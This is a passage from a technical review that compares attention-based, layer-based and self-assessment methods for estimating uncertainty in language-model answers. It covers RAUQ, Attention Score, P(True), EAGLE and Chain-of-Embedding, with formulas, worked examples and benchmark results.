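| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.187 | 1.675 |

The third confidence is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.592 = 0.187$, and the score is the average of the last column, 0.768. If the last attention weight had stayed at 0.6, the third confidence would be 0.424 and the score 0.496. Perplexity is 1.26 in both cases because the probabilities are the same.

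The drop also lowers the confidence of later tokens. A fourth token with a probability of 0.9 and an attention weight of 0.6 would have a confidence of 0.27 after the drop, but 0.38 without it. Vazhentsev and colleagues designed the recurrence to carry the drop forward because, once a model has written a wrong word, it may assign high probabilities to the words that follow from it, and those probabilities alone would make the rest of the answer look sound.

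Every layer uses the same token probabilities, so the layers' scores differ only because their attention weights differ. The fifth step therefore tends to pick the layer whose selected head gave the least weight to preceding tokens.

### Why the score depends on length

Suppose every token has the same probability $p$ and the same attention weight $a$. The confidence then moves towards a value that the recurrence leaves unchanged. Setting $c_i = c_{i-1} = c$ gives

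$$c = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,a\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{\alpha p}{1-(1-\alpha)a}.$$

Each token multiplies the distance to this fixed point by $(1-\alpha)a$, which is 0.48 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$, so the confidence gets close within a few tokens.

Now suppose $p = 1$ for every token. The confidence starts at 1 for the first token, drops to 0.68 for the second and 0.53 for the third, and keeps falling toward the fixed point of $0.2/0.52 = 0.385$. The answer's uncertainty score therefore rises with its length, from 0 for one token to 0.34 for three, 0.74 for ten and 0.96 for a very long answer, even though the model is certain of every token. The ten-token answer scores almost as high as the three-token answer with the attention drop. The confidence would stay at 1 only if the attention weight were 1 at every token.

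Neither the confidences nor the exponential of the negative score can therefore be read as a probability of being correct. A threshold set on short answers will also flag too many long ones. The effect is mostly confined to the first dozen or so tokens, so it matters more when comparing a two-word answer with a ten-word one than when comparing two summaries.

### How well RAUQ ranks answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on seven question-answering datasets, three summarisation datasets and two translation datasets. They measured PRR over the first half of the rejection curve and mostly graded answers with automatic quality scores. The table gives the mean over the twelve datasets for their four main models, all of them base models. (Focus, Simple Focus and Attention Score also use attention and are described further below.)

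| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Simple Focus | 0.345 | 0.300 | 0.382 | 0.292 |
| Sequence probability | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| Focus | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 0.278 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |
| Attention Score | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |

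RAUQ has the highest mean for every model and adds less than 1% to generation time. However, it beats perplexity by only 0.027 on average in PRR, and by only 0.716 to 0.710 in AUROC.

Much of that lead comes from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Without SciQ, the average lead in PRR falls to 0.009, and perplexity is very slightly ahead for Qwen and Falcon. Plain sequence probability does as well as RAUQ on SciQ (both average 0.49), but it fails elsewhere. On the dialogue summaries of SamSum, for example, its PRR with Llama is 0.05, against 0.46 for both perplexity and RAUQ. RAUQ leads partly because it avoids the worst failures of both baselines, and its dependence on length may be the reason. It penalises each extra token in short answers, as sequence probability does, but the penalty levels off in long answers, where RAUQ behaves more like perplexity.

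RAUQ was the outright best method in only 13 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. Seven of these were among the eight translation results, and in the eighth RAUQ trailed the best method by 0.002. Semantic Density, which samples several answers, beat RAUQ for all four models on the conversational questions of CoQA (0.380 against 0.265 for Llama). Sequence probability beat it for all four models on the news summaries of CNN/DailyMail. With Qwen on TruthfulQA, RAUQ's PRR was −0.02, no better than rejecting answers at random.

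The TruthfulQA results also show which errors the score misses. Of the Llama answers, 19 of the 20 with the highest uncertainty were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 with the lowest, and most of those 10 repeated common misconceptions. A model that has learned a falsehood well can produce it with high probability and ordinary attention weights.

RAUQ also worked on models from 360 million to 70 billion parameters and had the best average over tasks (0.401, against 0.385 for Simple Focus). The 70-billion-parameter Llama is a partial exception. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that RAUQ came second on question answering for this model, but in their table it is ninth of fifteen, at 0.360, with Semantic Density first at 0.385.

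### Different settings for instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text. Most models in use have had further training to follow instructions, and RAUQ needs different settings for them. Vazhentsev and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.9 and replace the probability $p_i$ with

$$s_i = \log|V| - H_i,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_i$ is the entropy of the token distribution. On Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, this change of signal raised the mean PRR from 0.367 to 0.400. On the base version of the same model, it made almost no difference (0.388 and 0.391).

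With $\alpha = 0.9$, the attention term has a weight of only 0.1 and adds little to the accuracy. Averaged over the three tasks for Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, RAUQ had a PRR of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy, which ignores attention. On translation with GPT-OSS-20B, mean token entropy was slightly better (0.532 against 0.525). The tables for base models leave out mean token entropy, so it is unclear how much of RAUQ's lead on those models would remain in the same comparison.

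Attention still matters at a weight of 0.1, because the entropy signal is much larger than a probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $s_i$ is 11.5 for a token predicted with certainty and 10.5 for one with an entropy of 1. If the previous confidence is 11, a drop in attention from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the new confidence by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 11 = 0.55$, as much as a rise of 0.6 in entropy. The larger scale also makes most scores negative. If every token is predicted with certainty and attention stays at 0.6, the confidence approaches 11.0 and the score approaches −2.4, so a threshold set for the probability version is useless for the entropy version.

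LM-Polygraph defaults to the probability version with $\alpha = 0.2$, so a user with an instruction-tuned model must turn on two options to get the recommended settings. The code matches the paper on 0.2 and 0.9 but differs on the two less common combinations. It uses 0.8 for entropy on a base model, where the paper's comparison uses 0.5, and 0.5 for probability on an instruction-tuned model, where the paper uses 0.6. The code also adds 1 to every score, which shifts any threshold but doesn't change rankings. With this addition, the worked example above would come out as 1.768.

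Vazhentsev and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.2$ using a small set of examples from outside the test domains, scored with Llama-3.1 8B, and used that value for every base model. For Llama, the best value was between 0.2 and 0.5 on every dataset except MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Other model families may need $\alpha$ checked separately on a few hundred labelled answers.

### Which parts of the formula matter

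Vazhentsev and colleagues changed the recurrence in several ways for the Llama base model.

| Formula for $c_i$ | Change | Mean PRR |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)a_i c_{i-1}$ | None (RAUQ) | 0.413 |
| $\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)a_i p_{i-1}$ | Uses only the previous token's probability | 0.399 |
| $\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)a_i$ | Carries nothing forward | 0.388 |
| $\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha)c_{i-1}$ | Leaves out attention | 0.330 |
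| $p_i a_i$ | Multiplies probability by attention | 0.322 |

Without attention, the method does worse than perplexity (0.370), which is what RAUQ reduces to at $\alpha = 1$. Carrying confidence forward is therefore harmful by itself and helps only when combined with attention. On SciQ, the PRR is 0.273 without attention and 0.485 without carrying confidence forward.

This comparison does not isolate the attention signal, because leaving out attention also removes the length effect. With $a_i = 1$, an answer whose tokens all have probability 1 keeps a confidence of 1 however long it is. A fairer test would set $a_i$ to a constant such as 0.6, which would keep the length effect but remove attention's information about individual tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report this test, which would take only a few minutes with saved token probabilities.

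Three variants of RAUQ test whether the drop in attention matters or its level. They compare each attention weight with the head's own average over earlier tokens, so that a head with generally low attention does not count against the answer. Their mean PRRs were 0.366, 0.361 and 0.289, all below that of plain RAUQ. Most of the best variant's shortfall comes from CNN/DailyMail, where it scored 0.096 and plain RAUQ scored 0.452.

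Results on CNN/DailyMail are weak evidence. What appears to be the same configuration of RAUQ has a PRR of 0.452 on that dataset in most of the paper's tables, but 0.157 and 0.189 in two others. This lowers its mean over all datasets from 0.413 to 0.388 and 0.395, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Differences of one or two hundredths between variants are therefore too small to guide a choice.

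By that standard, several settings hardly matter. Taking the maximum, median or mean over layers gives 0.413, 0.412 and 0.404. On the six datasets used to compare layers, the mean is 0.380 for the middle layers and 0.377 for all layers together, but only 0.320 for layer 30 alone. Replacing attention with a gradient-based measure also made little difference. The section after next discusses how that result affects what the signal means.

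How token confidences are combined into one score matters far more. Adding their logarithms instead of averaging them lowers the mean from 0.413 to 0.198, because uncertainty then accumulates over long answers. But on MMLU, where answers have at most three tokens, the sum does better (0.658 against 0.549).

Head selection is less stable than the paper's summary implies, but this seems harmless. In layers 12 and 13, RAUQ picked the same head for every answer in both datasets examined. In layer 14 on CoQA, it picked the most common head for only 27% of answers. Using 100 validation examples per task to fix the best head for each layer gave a mean PRR of 0.394, compared with 0.395 for selecting heads separately for each answer. A builder can therefore use the automatic selection, which needs no labels, and expect no loss in PRR.

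### Attention Score

A simpler method uses attention without token probabilities. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) proposed Attention Score, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself over all tokens in the prompt and answer, then over the heads in one layer. For a three-token text with self-attention weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.2 in a single head, the score is −0.84. (The first token's weight is always 1 because it has nothing else to attend to.) The score is based on the determinant of each head's attention matrix. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. For each head, the average logarithm is therefore the log determinant divided by the number of tokens.

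Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of hallucination. They tested the score on 334 passages from the FAVA dataset, half of which contained a hallucination. With Llama-2-7B processing the passages, the AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.532 for perplexity. But the 0.723 is for layer 21, the best of the 32 layers on those same passages, and they report that results vary widely between layers. On Llama-2-7B's own summaries, the best layer reached only 0.542, about the same as perplexity.

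Attention Score performed less well in later tests. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) used it as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets, where its AUROC ranged from about 0.49 to 0.67.

One reason for such weak results is that scores can vary more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, as Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) found in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They fed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct templated answers to multiplication, history and counting questions, some with the wrong number. For the largest errors, the AUROC was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting, using the best layer for each. When the three subjects were mixed together, the AUROC fell to 0.60. Answers that repeated themselves with a different number each time usually scored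 lower than correct ones, giving an AUROC of 0.08 on the mixed set, probably because repeated words attend to their earlier copies instead of themselves.

To address the mixing problem, Yeats and colleagues raised and lowered the number in the answer by 1, 2 and 5, scored the six altered versions, and measured how far the original stood out from them. For the smallest errors on the mixed set, this raised the AUROC of Attention Score from 0.55 to 0.89. The method requires six extra passes and a way to locate the number, so it suits short factual answers better than free text.

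Published work disagrees on whether high or low scores indicate wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues, like Sriramanan and colleagues, found higher scores for wrong answers. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula but treats low self-attention as the warning sign. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score* also counts low self-attention as uncertainty, and it sums the logarithms without dividing by length, so a longer prompt alone raises the uncertainty. RAUQ treats low attention as a warning too. If its "preceding token" weights are self-attention weights, as the wording about generation suggests, then low weights indicate a likely error under RAUQ but a likely correct answer under the original Attention Score. The direction is worth checking on one's own labelled answers before using either method.

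Vazhentsev and colleagues added parts of RAUQ to Attention Score one at a time, which helps to show where the accuracy comes from.

| Version, for Llama-3.1 8B | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score on prompt and answer | 0.069 |
| Answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Answer tokens and selected heads only | 0.144 |
| Full RAUQ, with token probabilities and recurrence | 0.413 |

Dropping the prompt makes sense because a long prompt would otherwise dominate the average. Selecting heads helped most on MMLU, where PRR rose from 0.232 to 0.414. But attention alone reached only 0.144, compared with 0.370 for perplexity, which doesn't use attention, so attention in RAUQ is best seen as a correction to token probabilities.

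Attention alone did much better on summaries from some models. For the two instruction-tuned models, Attention Score was the best method on summarisation, with PRRs of 0.321 and 0.230 against 0.196 and 0.150 for RAUQ. It was also narrowly the best for the base model Falcon-3 10B (0.192 against 0.181). Attention Score covers the article as well as the summary, so it may reflect how hard the article is to summarise.

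### Weighting token probabilities by attention

Another family of methods keeps the token probabilities and uses attention to decide how much each one counts. In the fifty-token answer from the opening section, the doubtful date (0.10, against 0.99 for every other token) barely lowers the geometric mean because its weight is only one fiftieth. If attention showed that the date mattered most and gave it a weight of 0.3, the weighted mean would be

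$$\exp(0.3\log 0.10 + 0.7\log 0.99) = 0.50.$$

As Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it, Contextualized Sequence Likelihood, a 2024 method, uses attention to important tokens in the input to reweight the tokens of the answer.

Focus, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to the later ones that attend to them. RAUQ's recurrence uses the same idea but follows only the link to the preceding token. Focus relies mainly on probability and entropy, but also uses a separate proxy model, word rarity and a tool that recognises names. Vazhentsev and colleagues made a reduced version for their comparison, Simple Focus, which uses only attention and token probabilities.

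The extra steps rarely helped in that comparison. Focus beat perplexity on average for only one of the four main models, Gemma-2 9B, largely because it had a PRR of 0.514 on medical questions, where RAUQ had 0.331. Simple Focus had a lower mean than perplexity for all four, though it beat perplexity on the smaller and larger models tested separately (0.385 against 0.358).

Most tokens in a long reasoning trace may have no bearing on the final answer. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) starts from the answer's tokens, finds the reasoning tokens they attend to most, and repeats the search from those until it finds no new ones. It uses the heads whose attention is most concentrated. Because some models give the start-of-text token a disproportionate share of attention, it sets attention to that token to zero. Otherwise, it could select heads just because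 they attend to the start of the text.

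## Reading self-assessment and hidden-state movement across layers

Layer-logit divergence and attention weights are by-products of writing an answer. A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right and measure the probability it assigns to "yes". The reply passes through the same layers as any other text, so the logit lens can show this probability at every layer. A second family of methods measures how the hidden state moves from layer to layer, without asking the model to assess itself.

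### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). After the model has answered, a second prompt repeats the question with the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". With $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the logits of the two letters,

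$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

If A leads by 2, P(True) is 0.88. If it leads by 0.2, P(True) is 0.55, although the model would write "A" both times.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, but those examples need labels. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers, but it requires generating several answers instead of one.

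More recent models judge their own answers only moderately well. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Ministral-3-3B, a small open model. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.57 for Ministral on TruthfulQA, 0.62 and 0.67 on MMLU, and 0.64 and 0.65 on the medical exam questions of MedMCQA. GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly, but it was better at judging its answers only on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation improves with size, but they compared models from a single family.

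A simpler alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence, but this often fails because the model gives nearly the same response every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for an entropy computed from its logits in one pass. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rate its answers to 300 GSM8K problems, once from 0 to 100 and once with yes or no. The rank correlations were 0.02 and −0.02.

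### Reading the rating at several layers

EAGLE, from Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, also asks for a rating but uses the whole distribution over possible ratings. Its prompt shows the question and the answer and asks for a digit from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). At the position that predicts the digit, EAGLE applies the output layer to the last $k$ hidden states and averages the logits with equal weights of $1/k$. It then applies softmax to the ten digits only and takes the expected digit:

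$$\bar z_s = \frac1k\sum_{\ell=L-k+1}^{L} z_s^{(\ell)}, \qquad C = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,\frac{e^{\bar z_s}}{\sum_{s'=0}^{9} e^{\bar z_{s'}}}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 9, so it has to be divided by 9 to serve as a probability.

Suppose only the digits 9, 5 and 0 matter, and the last layer gives them logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the expected digit is 8.7. If the previous layer gives all three digits a logit of 0, the averaged logits are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the expected digit falls to 7.4. Confidence, which is the expected digit divided by 9, drops from 0.96 to 0.83 even though the earlier layer contains no information about the answer. Averaging with a flat layer halves the logits, which is the same as raising the softmax temperature to 2.

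Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and flattening the output distribution can by itself correct much of that. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their own tuned model on three tasks.

Xiao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | ECE, P(True) | ECE, EAGLE | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, EAGLE |
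|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.288 | 0.032 | 0.605 | 0.616 |
| Llama3 70B | 0.150 | 0.031 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.217 | 0.140 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.146 | 0.062 | 0.550 | 0.648 |

The other baselines were semantic entropy, agreement between sampled answers, and Contextualized Sequence Likelihood. EAGLE had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest AUROC in 11. The comparison omits sequence probability and perplexity, so it is unclear whether EAGLE beats the scores that take the least compute.

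EAGLE improves calibration much more than ranking. For Llama3 8B on MMLU, it had an ECE of only 0.004 but an AUROC of 0.55, so it ranked answers little better than a constant confidence would.

The ablation also suggests that the earlier layers mainly flatten the distribution over digits. For Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, taking the most likely digit from the last layer gave an ECE of 0.279, and averaging the logits over several layers barely changed it (0.283), so the top digit probably stayed the same for most answers. Taking the expected digit gave an ECE of 0.188 with the last layer alone and 0.017 with the averaged logits. The ablation does not test the last layer with a temperature tuned on the same data, which would be a good control.

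Averaging probabilities instead of logits gave an ECE of 0.635 in the same test. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to lost information. However, the model answers about 70% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence is unlikely to produce an error that large, and most confidences must have been close to zero. A likelier cause is that the ten digits had little of the total probability in some layers and their probabilities were not rescaled to sum to one.

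The rating scale seems to matter more for ranking than the layers do. For Llama3 8B on GSM8K, EAGLE's AUROC was 0.683 with ten digits, 0.647 with five and 0.610 with two. P(True), which also has two options but uses only the last layer, scored 0.675. The wording also matters, since asking for an explanation before the digit raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.017 to 0.136. EAGLE fits no parameters, but it is not entirely label-free because Xiao and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled data.

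### Asking before there is an answer

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Confidence, a method that estimates whether a model can answer a question before it writes anything. The prompt asks the model whether it is capable of answering the question and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". P(Yes) is the probability of "Yes" under a softmax over only those two tokens. Internal Confidence uses the model's existing output layer, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had trained an extra output to make the same prediction.

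The method computes P(Yes) at every layer $\ell$ for each of the last few positions $n$ in the prompt, then takes a weighted average:

$$IC = \sum_n\sum_\ell w_n\,w_\ell\,P(\text{Yes}\mid h_n^{(\ell)}), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha(i-j)^2}}{\sum_{j'}e^{-\alpha(i-j')^2}}.$$

Here $i$ is the centre, which by default is the last layer and the last position, and $\alpha = 1$. By this formula the last layer has a weight of 0.72, the one before it 0.27 and the third from last 0.01. The weights over positions are the same. The single cell at the last layer and position therefore has 52% of the total weight, and the four cells in that corner have 97%. (The paper's own measure of concentration comes to 0.86 for these weights, but it reports about 0.7, so the code may spread them more widely.)

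The table gives the AUROC averaged over TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K. Chen, de Melo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the model answered it correctly when always choosing the most probable token.

| Score | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| P(Yes), last layer and position | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.609 |
| P(Yes), plain average | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.635 |
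| Improbability of the question | 0.579 | 0.587 | 0.596 |

The last row is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the question's tokens. It involves no self-assessment, yet on GSM8K it did better than Internal Confidence for Phi (0.636 against 0.539) and about as well for Llama and Qwen. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens lowered the score to about 0.54 for all three models, so most of the sum's predictive power on GSM8K comes from the length of the problem.

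Internal Confidence is not always better calibrated than simpler signals, although Chen, de Melo and colleagues write that it consistently has a lower ECE. In their table, its ECE with Qwen on TriviaQA was 0.265, against 0.035 for the plain average. With Phi, P(Yes) from the last layer and position was better calibrated on all three datasets.

Scores that use the finished answer usually have a higher AUROC than Internal Confidence. With Qwen, sequence probability scored 0.769 on TriviaQA and Internal Confidence 0.719; on SciQ they scored 0.703 and 0.626. The gap was smallest on GSM8K (0.685 against 0.668), though the paper calls Internal Confidence the best there. Internal Confidence is faster, at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question. The reported speed-ups over other methods are rough, because the paper gives very different running times for perplexity and sequence probability, which need the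 same generation.

The default centre can also fail badly. On TruthfulQA, P(Yes) at the last layer and position had an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi, so the model was more likely to say yes to questions it got wrong. Chen, de Melo and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to find a better centre for this dataset, which turned out to be layer 9 for Phi, layer 7 for Llama and layer 23 for Qwen. The Internal Confidence results on TruthfulQA are therefore not label-free, unlike those in the table above for Llama and Qwen. (Phi also had two examples in its prompt.)

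### The length and angle of the path

Chain-of-Embedding works without asking the model about its confidence. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one vector per layer, from $\bar h^{(0)}$ (the input embeddings) to $\bar h^{(L)}$. They treat these vectors as points on a path and measure the length $M_\ell$ of each step and the angle $A_\ell$ between the vectors at its two ends. Since each layer adds to the hidden state, $M_\ell$ is the size of the layer's average addition across the tokens.

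Wang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have longer steps and smaller angles. Their first score, CoE-R, subtracts angles from lengths after dividing each by its value for the direct route from start to end:

$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac1L\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{direct}}}-\frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{direct}}}\right).$$

CoE-C turns each step into an arrow of length $M_\ell$ pointing in direction $A_\ell$, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the result:

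$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac1L\left|\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}M_\ell\,e^{iA_\ell}\right|.$$

Higher values of either score are meant to indicate a correct answer. For example, in a model with two layers and two-dimensional hidden states, two answers could both start at (1, 0) and end at (0, 2) but pass through different points after the first layer. The direct route has a length of 2.24 and an angle of 90°.

| | Through (3, 3) | Through (−1, 1) |
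|---|---|---|
| Step lengths | 3.61 and 3.16 | 2.24 and 1.41 |
| Angles | 45° and 45° | 135° and 45° |
| Mean length / direct length | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| Mean angle / direct angle | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CoE-R | 1.01 | −0.18 |
| CoE-C | 3.38 | 1.32 |

Both scores favour the first answer, which makes the wider detour, but they respond differently to other changes. Doubling every vector leaves CoE-R unchanged but doubles CoE-C, because CoE-C does not divide by the direct length. Raising both angles of the first path to 90° would leave CoE-C at 3.38, since the arrows would still point the same way as each other. CoE-C therefore reflects how much the angles differ between steps, not how large they are.

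The angles contribute little to CoE-C. For Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, step length alone came within 0.016 of CoE-C's AUROC in all four domains tested. CoE-C may therefore partly measure how long the answer is, because when a long answer's token vectors point in different directions, they cancel more in the average, which shortens the steps. Wang and colleagues did not include answer length among their ten baselines.

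The main results are AUROCs averaged over seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Domain | P(True) | Perplexity | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.466 | 0.550 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.476 | 0.548 | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.504 | 0.587 | 0.665 | 0.650 |

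P(True) was no better than chance here, although Xiao and colleagues measured averages of 0.55 to 0.69 with similar models. CoE-R's lower mean in mathematics comes largely from Qwen1.5-7B, where its AUROC was 0.384 and CoE-C's was 0.772. Both methods work without labels, so a user would have had no warning that CoE-R tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Embedding again on five models. Its baseline figures for three of them are identical to those Wang and colleagues had reported, so the best new evidence comes from the other two. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-14B, CoE-R and CoE-C had AUROCs of 0.605 and 0.620, slightly below perplexity (0.625) and well below energy (0.720), a score based on the overall size of the final logits. Energy also beat both CoE scores on Qwen2-1.5B, but it had done badly on the older models, so neither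 approach is a safe default.

Circe adds a signal from inside the layers. It runs each feed-forward network with and without the attention update from the same layer, takes the difference between the two outputs, and measures how closely that difference aligns with attention updates from earlier layers. Combining this signal with token probability and a score similar to CoE-R gave a mean AUROC of 0.774 on mathematics, compared with 0.701 for CoE-C. Miao and colleagues chose the weights for each domain using development data, so part of the gain may come from that tuning.

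### How each token approaches its final state

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, follow each token separately. For every layer they compute $s^{(\ell)}$, the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the same token's final hidden state. They smooth this curve and look for its sharpest bend, $\tau$, from layer 10 onwards. The stability score is one minus the variance of the similarities up to $\tau$. The convergence score is the average slope after it. The similarity at the last layer is always 1, so the intermediate terms cancel and the slope simplifies to

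$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1-s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}.$$

This formula can rate a token that converges later as more certain, even though Bu and colleagues observed that uncertain tokens converge more slowly. In a 32-layer model, for example, a token with a similarity of 0.9 at a bend in layer 16 has a convergence score of 0.006, while one with a similarity of 0.4 at a bend in layer 28 has a higher score, 0.15, and so counts as more certain.

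The method adds half of each score and weights each token by the last token's attention to it in one head of the final layer. Bu and colleagues call the result uncertainty, but it rises with confidence, so a pipeline that expects uncertainty must first reverse its sign.

The method fits no parameters to labelled answers. The equal weights, the smoothing window and the starting layer are fixed, though the weights can instead be tuned on a validation set. The attention head is chosen without labels, as the one whose attention is most spread out, on average, over a sample of texts from the task.

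Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Their method had the highest AUROC in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, including 0.837 for Llama 8B on Natural Questions, against 0.751 for semantic entropy. The ablation makes these results harder to trust. For Qwen 7B on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, the stability score alone had an AUROC of 0.410 and the convergence score 0.498, yet together they reached 0.719. Two nearly useless scores can combine into a good one if their errors cancel, but Bu and colleagues do not show that this happens. Reproducing this result on one's own model would be a sensible first step before using the method.

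### What each method needs

| Method | Extra prompt | Extra pass | Finished answer | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, or solved examples |
| EAGLE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels for tuning |
| Internal Confidence | Yes | Yes, over the question only | No | None by default |
| Chain-of-Embedding | No | No | Yes | None |
| Hidden-state dynamics | No | No | Yes | Unlabelled texts to choose a head |

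P(True) is the only one that works without access to hidden states. It needs only token probabilities from the interface, so Kapikiran and colleagues could run it on GPT-4.1. Internal Confidence is the only one that can prevent a generation, for example by sending a question to document retrieval first. If the model answers anyway, the extra pass saves nothing. Internal Confidence also cannot help choose between several answers to the same question, because they would all have the same score. EAGLE can help with that choice. When Xiao and colleagues sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 74.8% for Llama3 8B.

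## What a high or low value can be taken to mean

An internal signal may count as interpretable if its formula is easy to follow, if users can trace a score to a token or attention head, or if users can learn from its value why the model made an error. Most of the methods described so far have simple formulas, and many allow tracing. There is very little evidence that any of them explains the model's errors, and researchers disagree on whether some of the signals should be high or low when an answer is correct.

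### From a simple formula to a cause

If a score has a simple formula, a builder can calculate it by hand and see how each input changes it, but the formula does not explain the inputs. For example, a builder can know that an attention weight is one share of a weighted average without knowing what the attention head contributes to the answer.

A score is easy to trace to particular tokens when it is a sum of token scores. In the three-token RAUQ example, the negative logarithms were 0.105, 0.524 and 1.675, so the third token accounts for 73% of the score. But a correct word can also score badly if it follows a doubtful one, because RAUQ carries low confidence forward. Chain-of-Embedding averages the hidden states of all tokens before it computes a score, so the score can be divided among layers but not among tokens.

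A causal claim is much stronger, because it means that the error would have been less likely if the signal had been different. No calculation on the score can test this.

### Opposite readings of change between layers

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning traces with more late-settling tokens tend to be correct, and they interpret late settling as effort. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) assume nearly the opposite in *Listen to the Layers*. They expect a model recalling a fact to represent it stably in its middle layers, so they treat disagreement between those layers as a sign of hallucination.

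Three other studies make a high or low value harder to interpret. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts how many intermediate layers predict the same answer as the final one, and finds more agreement when the answer is correct. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) finds that low confidence in the last few layers is associated with wrong answers. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) associates errors with both low and very high divergence.

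| Study | Measure | Where | Sign of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Share of tokens that settle late | Whole reasoning trace | High |
| Subbalakshmi and colleagues | Cosine distance between hidden states | Short spans, middle third of the layers | Low |
| Xie and colleagues | Share of layers that agree with the final answer | Answer token, all layers | High |
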